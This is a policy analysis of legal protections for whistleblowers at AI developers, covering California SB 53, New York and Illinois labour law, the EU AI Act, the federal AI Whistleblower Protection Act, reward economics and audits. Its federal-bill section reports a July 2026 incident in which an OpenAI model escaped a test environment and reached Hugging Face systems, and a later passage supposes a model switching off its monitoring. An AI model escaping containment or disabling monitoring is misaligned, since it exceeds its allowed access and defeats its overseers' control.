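The main complaint about SB 53 is that it covers too few people. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing risk. The enacted version protects only an employee who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team qualifies, but a programmer who overhears that a test was faked may not. An outside specialist hired to attack the model to find its flaws may not qualify either, although such a specialist could know more about the danger than most of the staff.

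California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, still protects the programmer. It covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency or a manager, so she could report the faked test as a breach of SB 53. The narrow definition does the most harm where no rule has been broken, because section 1102.5 does not cover reports of danger alone.

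The Bloomberg Government commentary *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that people will stay silent under SB 53 because it gives them no way to recover what they lose by speaking up. The commentary still calls SB 53 the "high-water mark of protection in our states", which is true of laws written for AI. New York's ordinary labour law may be better for workers who aren't on a safety team.

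### New York, Illinois and the patchwork

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly, and let the state attorney general sue those that do not. A proposed version included protections for employees but did not use the word "whistleblower", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

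A worker in New York is better off relying on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which has covered private employers since the 1980s. Amendments that took effect in January 2022 widened it, and it now protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no threshold of 50 casualties and does not require the worker to belong to a safety team. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and, where the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

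In 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, she could act against a company under the state's data security statute, the federal computer crime statute, her general civil powers and, from January, the RAISE Act. All of these require a breach of some kind. A worker who reports a legal but dangerous model may therefore keep her job under section 740 even though the attorney general has no case against the company.

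Someone using the portal could also overlook a condition of Section 740, which normally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for example if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably expects managers to destroy the evidence. Under Dodd-Frank, by contrast, the advice is to contact the SEC first. Someone who works for an AI company in New York and suspects both a danger and a fraud on investors would be wise to see a lawyer before telling anyone.

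Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act in a similar way, and since January 2025 the Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois is now an exception among the states alongside New York, which Sayidali and colleagues treat as the only one. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

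Other states usually protect employees who report illegality. Connecticut's general statute, for example, protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a public body. Most AI developers are in California or New York, so differences between state laws matter less than they would in banking or trucking, but remote staff and data centre workers can be in any state.

The federal defence contractor statute may protect some employees of AI companies who don't know about it. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and in 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. An engineer at one of these companies who reported such a danger to an inspector general could claim the statute's protection, though the company would probably argue that the danger was unrelated to its defence work.

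### Europe puts the duty first

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Failure to deal with a danger can therefore be a breach of law, which whistleblower statutes usually require for a report to be protected.

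From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An employee in Paris or Dublin who reports a breach and then loses her job can rely on the directive's presumption that her employer retaliated. In some circumstances she can also go to the press, which makes this the only protection here that comes close to the requests in the 2024 letter.

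The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, eight months before the legal protection applied. Anyone with inside knowledge may use the channel, but most of the employees who build the largest models work outside Europe. A Californian who reported her Californian employer, for example, would probably struggle to enforce the directive, because European countries apply it through their own courts and employment law.

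The table sets out the main laws, with the federal bill for comparison.

| Law | In force | Whom it covers | Must there be a breach of law? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety-risk staff of frontier developers | No, if the danger is catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Since the 1980s | Employees | Yes, or a reasonable belief in one | Government agencies, managers |
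| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Wider version since January 2022 | Current and former employees, many contractors | No | Public bodies, usually after the employer |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Wider version since January 2025 | Employees | No | Government agencies, managers |
| EU directive, for AI Act breaches | August 2026 | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Yes, including a very probable future one | Internal channel, authorities, the public under conditions |
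| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | Current and former employees and contractors | No | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

### Dismissals in dispute

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had objected to a planned product launch, which the Wall Street Journal identified as an "adult mode", and had raised concerns about child safety some weeks before. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and denied any connection with the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible for an outsider to tell who is right.

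Even if her account is correct, the law might not help her much. SB 53 had just come into force, but harm to children from sexual content would not normally meet its definition of catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal. California employers can usually dismiss an executive for telling colleagues that a lawful product is a bad idea, even if giving such advice is part of her job.

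Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that he warned senior managers, including the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and that Meta retaliated and then dismissed him. Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance, that his claims are distorted, and that the Labor Department had already rejected his complaint.

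Meta is a large AI developer, and although Baig's case isn't about AI, it shows how a security specialist has to frame a complaint to fit existing law. Baig relies on Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports of fraud on shareholders, so he has to connect weak controls on user data with what Meta told its investors. An engineer who raised the same problem at a company with no public shareholders would usually have no Sarbanes-Oxley claim.

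Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against theft by foreign governments. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI has said that raising those concerns did not lead to his dismissal. No federal statute specifically protected private employees who gave that kind of warning, and none does now.

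### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill that gap. It would protect two kinds of report. The first covers an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Aschenbrenner's memo sounds like an example. The second covers an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

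The last part matters most because it doesn't require a rule to have been broken. Sayidali and colleagues apply it to the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government agency. SB 53 would have protected her if she worked on safety and the company was departing from its published framework. Otherwise, she would have needed to foresee a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that the company was ignoring a specific danger.

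Under this wording, the violation is the *failure to respond* to a danger, so a danger that the company is handling sensibly does not qualify. If Ruth reported a flaw on Monday and her manager began a serious investigation on Tuesday, a further report to Congress on Wednesday might be hard to defend, unless she reasonably believed that the investigation was a sham. This gives companies a good reason to investigate quickly and keep a record.

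The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer, including hospitals and banks that use AI as well as the developers. It bars retaliation in the terms of employment or "post-employment", which might cover cancelling a former employee's equity. No contract could waive its rights, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into private arbitration. Under the bill, Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's agreement and still gone to Congress, but he would not have been protected if he criticised the company in public, because the press is not on the bill's list of recipients.

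An employee would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, and could take the case to a jury if the department was too slow. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs, but no share of any fine. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that a whistleblower might still earn money under the False Claims Act if the company had defrauded the government.

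Legal 500 also highlights the bill's six-year time limit as generous, but that limit applies to lawsuits, and an employee must complain to the department before suing. For the complaint, the bill borrows the procedure of AIR-21, the aviation statute, which allows 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley sets its own deadline, now 180 days, but the bill does not. If courts read the bill literally, a dismissed engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer would miss the complaint deadline and be unable to sue. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints failed because they were filed late, when the limit was also 90 days.

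Chuck Grassley and five other US senators, three of them Democrats, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office later announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass.

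In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote. A single senator can block it by objecting (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, on a different bill). On 5 November Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the defence bill, with controls on chip exports getting most of the attention. Democrats take over both chambers in January. That need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, though Grassley will lose the influence that comes with the majority.

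### Could Congress take away what the states have given?

Other federal proposals could weaken employees' protection by displacing state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that his administration considers onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one.

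Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, and would suspend for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Trahan's office told Broadband Breakfast that the draft would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

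State laws of general application, such as those on privacy and civil rights, would remain. California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should survive because they apply to every industry. The employee provisions of SB 53 are more at risk because they are part of a frontier AI law. The draft also contains whistleblower protections, so whether employees gained or lost would depend on how the final text compared with SB 53.

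An engineer could also lose a right even if the employee provisions stayed the same. If federal law displaced California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, a company that skipped a promised test would no longer be breaking SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect Ruth for reporting the skipped test only if the federal law imposed a similar duty.

The draft has since been split into 11 bills. The safety rules are in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Under that version, states could still give AI employees more protection than Congress does.

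## Which lessons carry over to AI development?

The older programmes worked best when an insider could prove that her employer had broken a clear rule and the state could collect a large sum. AI developers employ many people with access to such proof. But the rules are new, the companies write some of them, and California's fines are too small to fund a reward that would matter to a well-paid engineer. The case for protecting AI whistleblowers is stronger than the case for rewarding them, because protection does not depend on a fine.

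### A rule that someone can break

Under California's SB 53, a larger developer breaks the law if it skips a test promised in its published safety framework, but the promise may be vague. Suppose Ruth, who now tests AI models, finds that her company released one without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the framework promised only "testing appropriate to the risk", her manager can say that no test was appropriate. A company that promises less can therefore leave whistleblowers with fewer violations to report.

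In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports, and mentioned cybersecurity, where people can report risks in good faith. SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, closed part of that gap.

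AI development partly meets this condition, and would meet it better if regulators specified which tests a company must run. A duty to report incidents by a fixed deadline also helps, because an official can easily check whether a report arrived.

The lessons from fraud carry over far more directly to chip smuggling than to unsafe models. The rules on chips are already clear. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers have taken some to China. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring such cases to the agency that enforces the restrictions. A shipping clerk who sees two delivery addresses for one crate has much the same evidence as an accountant who sees two sets of books, and the government can tie a fine to the chips' price.

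### What a share of the fine would buy

Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act pays whistleblowers. If each law adopted the American range of 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, the largest reward under SB 53 would be $300,000 per violation, because the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its largest reward would be at least €4.5 million.

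| Case | Largest fine | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| SB 53, five violations | $5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| AI Act, turnover of €200 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| AI Act, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million | €90 million |

An AI engineer who is dismissed can lose much more than $300,000. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at the developer Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. If half of that pay is equity and four years' worth is granted up front, an engineer dismissed soon after the grant could forfeit about $1.1 million.

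Suppose dismissal would cost Ruth $1 million in equity, and she would receive 30 per cent of the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, which is $1 million. After paying her lawyer a third of the award, she would have $200,000, so she would be $800,000 worse off even if the award were certain. For her expected award after legal fees to cover the loss, the fine would have to be $5 million if she were certain of an award and $50 million if she had a 10 per cent chance of one.

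A more generous percentage would not solve this. Beri and Baker recommend a share above 10 to 30 per cent unless fines are large, but they add that a reward must stay below the fine, or an employee and her company could stage a breach and split the surplus. An award for one violation of SB 53 would therefore have to be under $1 million. If California also copied the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million in sanctions, no single violation could qualify for an award. The $1 million cap on fines also weakens deterrence. SB 53's duty to publish a framework begins at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than a day.

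If a whistleblower received 30 per cent of a maximum European fine of €300 million, she would keep €60 million after her lawyer took a third. If she risked €1 million by reporting, she would break even with about a 1 in 60 chance of that award. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the fine were €3 million, or 1 per cent of the maximum, she would keep €600,000 and lose money even if the award were certain.

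Europe therefore has fines that could support rewards but offers none, while California's fines would have to rise a great deal before a percentage of them was worth offering. Compensation for lost equity could help in the meantime. Gitau and colleagues favour letting a whistleblower who suffers retaliation receive her unvested shares early, which would cost the company more if its value had risen. This would not require a fine, though she would still have to prove the retaliation.

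### An agency able to judge the report

If Ruth reports that her company skipped a promised test, an official can check by asking for the results. If she reports that the company ran the test badly and underestimated what the model can do, the official needs specialists, access to the model and time to repeat the work. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so two competent specialists might disagree.

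Access to the AI system matters because documents alone may not settle a whistleblower's claim. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article about biased algorithms, explains that reading a program's source code reveals little about its effects. Investigators have to put data into the program and see what comes out. Source code reveals even less about a large language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training.

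The agency would also need enough staff. Beri and Baker note criticism of the SEC's whistleblower office, which has had 30 to 50 employees to handle tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would cover a much smaller industry, but each technical report could take weeks to examine.

At present, regulators can probably judge whether a test is missing or an incident report is late, but not whether a disputed danger is real. That would change if an agency could demand access to a model and call on independent engineers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when a reactor worker raises a concern. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could borrow the expertise of federal AI institutions.

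### Insiders who hold proof

This is the condition AI development meets best. Test results, training logs and messages between colleagues are written records that employees may see long before any outsider. Volkswagen is a close parallel from another industry. As Katyal describes, its diesel cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road, and trade secrecy kept the software from outside scrutiny for years. An engineer who had seen the code could have explained the deception to a regulator.

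Trade secret law can frighten such an engineer, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing under seal. Katyal values the breadth of "violation of law", which extends beyond securities and government fraud.

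The wording still leaves out an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. If Ruth sent secret test results to an official to show that a lawful model was dangerous, she might not qualify for this immunity, even if a whistleblower law protected her job. The Act also gives no immunity for disclosures to journalists, academics or watchdog groups.

Immunity also does not let someone copy everything within reach. Katyal cites a case in which an employee had kept a large number of confidential documents, and the judge said whistleblower policy did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of them. An employee of an AI company is safer taking only the few records that support her claim, though she may not know which ones those are.

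Some people with evidence of wrongdoing do not work for the developer. Outside evaluators, for example, often test a model under a partnership with the developer, without a paid contract. They could discover that the developer published only its favourable results, but Gitau and colleagues argue that the federal bill would not protect them because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. SB 53 may not cover them either.

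### Finding work afterwards

Developers compete hard for AI researchers. Beri and Baker mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher in such demand could probably find another job after reporting an employer.

Most employees are not in that position, and only a few companies train frontier models. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, which makes it hard to hide a reputation for reporting. A safety specialist could look for work at an independent evaluator, but it might rely on her former employer for access to models and hesitate to hire her. A law can forbid blacklisting, but she would struggle to prove that blacklisting was the reason employers didn't respond to her.

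Dismissal also threatens some employees' right to stay in the country. Many people at frontier developers hold H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship, according to Gitau and colleagues. They propose that an employee who can credibly show that retaliation has put her immigration status at risk should receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years. She would not have to win her complaint first, and could renew the permission and protection while it was pending.

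Safety complaints fell after the immigration raid in North Carolina, which supports the idea that fear about immigration status silences workers. However, the remedy could encourage false reports. In the laboratory game, employees filed many more false reports when any report protected their jobs, and the right to remain in a country may be worth more than a job. Requiring a credible showing would screen out some weak complaints, but the screening would have to be quick.

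### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker looked for lessons in 30 real whistleblowing cases, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 items of information from interviews and news reports and leaving an item blank when they were unsure.

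Many results are ranges because of blanks in the data. For example, 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and the evidence was unclear for another three, so the rate is 57 to 67 per cent. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

At least 26 people (87 per cent) seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least ten also held a grudge. Half reported inside their organisation first, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside it. At least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many feared retaliation.

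A sample of famous cases is a poor guide to the typical whistleblower. It seldom includes people whose managers quietly fixed the problem or people whom everybody ignored. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, leaked government secrets to publishers, which is very different from reporting confidentially to a regulator. Beri and Baker acknowledge these biases and point out that other studies also found strong moral motives and a shift towards reporting outside the organisation.

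The sample is also small, so even if the 30 were representative of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate of about 39 to 73 per cent. Because everyone in the sample reported, the study cannot show which fears stop people from reporting. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent but found too little to publish.

One proposal for an AI whistleblower office contains ten recommendations. Whistleblowers should receive a large share of the fine, and fines should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The proposal also includes a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face violence, anonymous reporting and strong cybersecurity. The office should have enough staff to assess tips, make itself known through press releases and mandatory training, and win trust through endorsements from officials and industry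 leaders. It should also have advisers who can tell uncertain employees whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

The 30 cases support the advice on retaliation and trust better than the advice on rewards. Money seems to have motivated only eight people, but only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker therefore rely on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record for their advice on rewards.

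### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

Gitau and colleagues want to strengthen the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. Both organisations want stronger protection, so their evidence is best judged separately from their advocacy.

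They would delete the phrase about a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. With it, Ruth would have to show both that the danger was real and that her company had handled it badly. If her manager opened a file and assigned nobody to it, the company could say it had responded. They add that federal employees have been protected for about three decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger", without having to prove anything about the response. Deleting the phrase would weaken a company's incentive to investigate quickly, but it would make the law much clearer to someone deciding whether to speak.

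They would also protect reports of breaches of state AI law, which matters because the states have legislated faster than Congress. Another amendment would protect people who help a colleague make a report. This could ease the problem in the hospital whistleblowing model, where a nurse who reports needs colleagues to back her up.

Other amendments would increase the penalties for retaliation. Back pay would explicitly include equity, which courts have treated inconsistently. A company that retaliated could be fined up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and managers who took part could go to prison. The fine would apply only to the retaliation and would not penalise the company for the danger the whistleblower had reported.

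Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious, setting out choices for lawmakers without endorsing a bill. They say that wider coverage of contractors could improve accountability but would cost developers more, because developers might need extra reporting channels. They deliberately leave aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, and they don't discuss paying whistleblowers.

The table compares the main proposals with the evidence from other industries. "Indirect" means researchers have tested the idea behind a proposal but not the proposal itself.

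| Proposal | Proposed or discussed by | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect reports of danger that break no law | Gitau and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues | Serious accidents fell by roughly a tenth after courts protected workers | Indirect |
| Pay a share of the fine | Beri and Baker | More fraud suits followed when expected payments rose | Tested for fraud only |
| Staff the office well enough to assess tips | Beri and Baker | Israeli tax receipts fell after news that officials were not using tips | Indirect |
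| Count equity as back pay | Gitau and colleagues | Safety complaints rose when unemployment benefits did | Indirect |
| Protect immigration status | Gitau and colleagues | Safety complaints fell after an immigration raid | Indirect |
| Fine companies that retaliate | Gitau and colleagues | State laws with punitive damages reduced injuries more than others | Indirect |
| Presume retaliation if punishment follows within 90 days | Gitau and colleagues | A similar rule in California | Legal analogy |
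| Protect outside evaluators | Gitau and colleagues; discussed by Bommasani and colleagues | Laws covering contractors' staff | Legal analogy |
| Ban contracts that discourage reports | Gitau and colleagues | SEC cases against such contracts | Legal analogy |
| Protect some disclosures to the public | Gitau and colleagues | The European Union's directive | Legal analogy |

A legal analogy can still be a good reason to act. We don't need an experiment to know that a lifelong ban on criticism discourages criticism. But we can't estimate from the analogy how many more people would come forward.

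Many early complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act failed because the Act did not cover the company or the subject of the complaint. This suggests giving priority to amendments that widen who and what the bill covers. They may help more people than the 90-day presumption, which matters only to those the bill already covers.

### Leaks, speculation and silence

An employee who wants to prove that a model can help someone make a pathogen might attach the model's answers to her report. The answers would do little harm if she sent them to a regulator with secure systems, but they could help a terrorist if a newspaper printed them. Federal agencies have long handled sensitive commercial information. Katyal notes that the Food and Drug Administration receives manufacturing methods and keeps them secret, and that a company can sue the government if it improperly discloses a trade secret.

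The proposal to protect public disclosure carries more risk. Gitau and colleagues would allow it when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a danger is imminent and serious. They exclude classified information, but that exclusion may not cover a technique for defeating a model's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a better rule, under which general information about a risk can be public but details of a specific weakness go first to those who can fix it. A statute based on that rule could protect an employee who told a journalist that her company had released a model after it failed a safety test, but not one who published instructions for repeating the failure.

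Speculative reports are a second concern, because people in AI disagree about dangers that have not happened. The requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" excludes some of these reports. An employee who believes that AI will eventually harm humanity has not described a specific danger, but one who reports seeing a model switch off its monitoring in three tests probably has. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts applying this standard have not required federal employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

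Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how likely they are to lead to fines. Suppose following a rule costs a company $2 million, and the fine for breaking it is $10 million. If the agency fines half of the companies that break the rule and 10 per cent of those that follow it, compliance cuts a company's expected fine from $5 million to $1 million. That saves $4 million, more than compliance costs. If poor investigators fine 40 per cent of the companies that follow the rule, compliance saves only $1 million, and a company that cares only about money will break the rule. An agency can avoid this by protecting everyone who reports in good faith and fining companies only on strong evidence.

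The third concern is that employees might stop speaking frankly with one another. Safety researchers have to write down how a model might fail, and a manager who feared seeing those notes in a complaint could ask the researchers to write less or limit who reads the notes. Katyal raises this possibility and quotes a lawyer who said that people "cannot disclose if they have no access to the information".

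Companies also have a good reason to restrict access. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to protect their models from theft through measures such as access controls and insider-threat detection. The same controls would leave fewer employees able to prove wrongdoing. A company could reduce this conflict by limiting who can copy a model while letting more staff read its safety results.

Evidence from other industries is mildly reassuring. In one study, the share of whistleblowers who told their company before suing did not fall when rewards for reporting fraud grew. In another, companies whose internal hotlines received more reports faced fewer lawsuits. Neither study covered research laboratories, where employees are expected to question the product as part of their work.

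### Would audits or incident reports do better?

Unlike whistleblowing, audits don't require anyone to risk a career. They can also find dangers that no employee knows about. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only when a user combines two unusual requests. If nobody at the company has tried the combination, no employee can report the problem. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent testers are more numerous and have more varied experience than a company's own team, and that they have no commercial ties to the company.

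However, outside testers depend on the company's permission. Terms of service often prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for independent evaluation. Testers with permission may still get too little time or access to find much. If the company knows about the dangerous combination but leaves it out of the file it gives testers, they may never find it, but the employee who wrote the original note would know it was missing.

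Employees seem to uncover more fraud than auditors do. Katyal cites a newspaper report that employee tips first exposed nearly 40 per cent of cases, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Dyck and colleagues found a far lower share for employees in their study of large companies, which covered only frauds that became public. But in the same study, auditors exposed a much larger share of frauds after new rules gave them more responsibility, so their poor record before then does not show that audits can't work.

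Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that combines these approaches. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, report major safety incidents and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

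Critics of Anthropic's proposed AI bill doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers could end up paying the evaluators' salaries. Financial auditors face the same conflict because the companies they examine pay them. Legal protection for evaluators who report pressure to soften a finding would not remove the conflict, but it would make applying that pressure riskier for developers.

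Regulators can learn from incident reports about harms that nobody predicted, and companies have to write one only when something has gone wrong. But companies may not file them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. If a careful company reports all four of its incidents and a careless one reports one of its twelve, the careless company looks four times safer. An employee can tell the regulator about the other eleven, and each missing report is a breach that an official can verify.

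Incident reporting also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks would cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably much larger.

Beri and Baker warn that companies could use a very generous whistleblower programme as an argument against audits, and suggest introducing one gradually. The delay would make little difference in California, where rewards could only be small until the fines rose. Meanwhile, audits and incident reports would create the precise duties and train the expert officials that a reward programme needs. Protection from retaliation need not be delayed, because an employee can use it as soon as she sees a danger.
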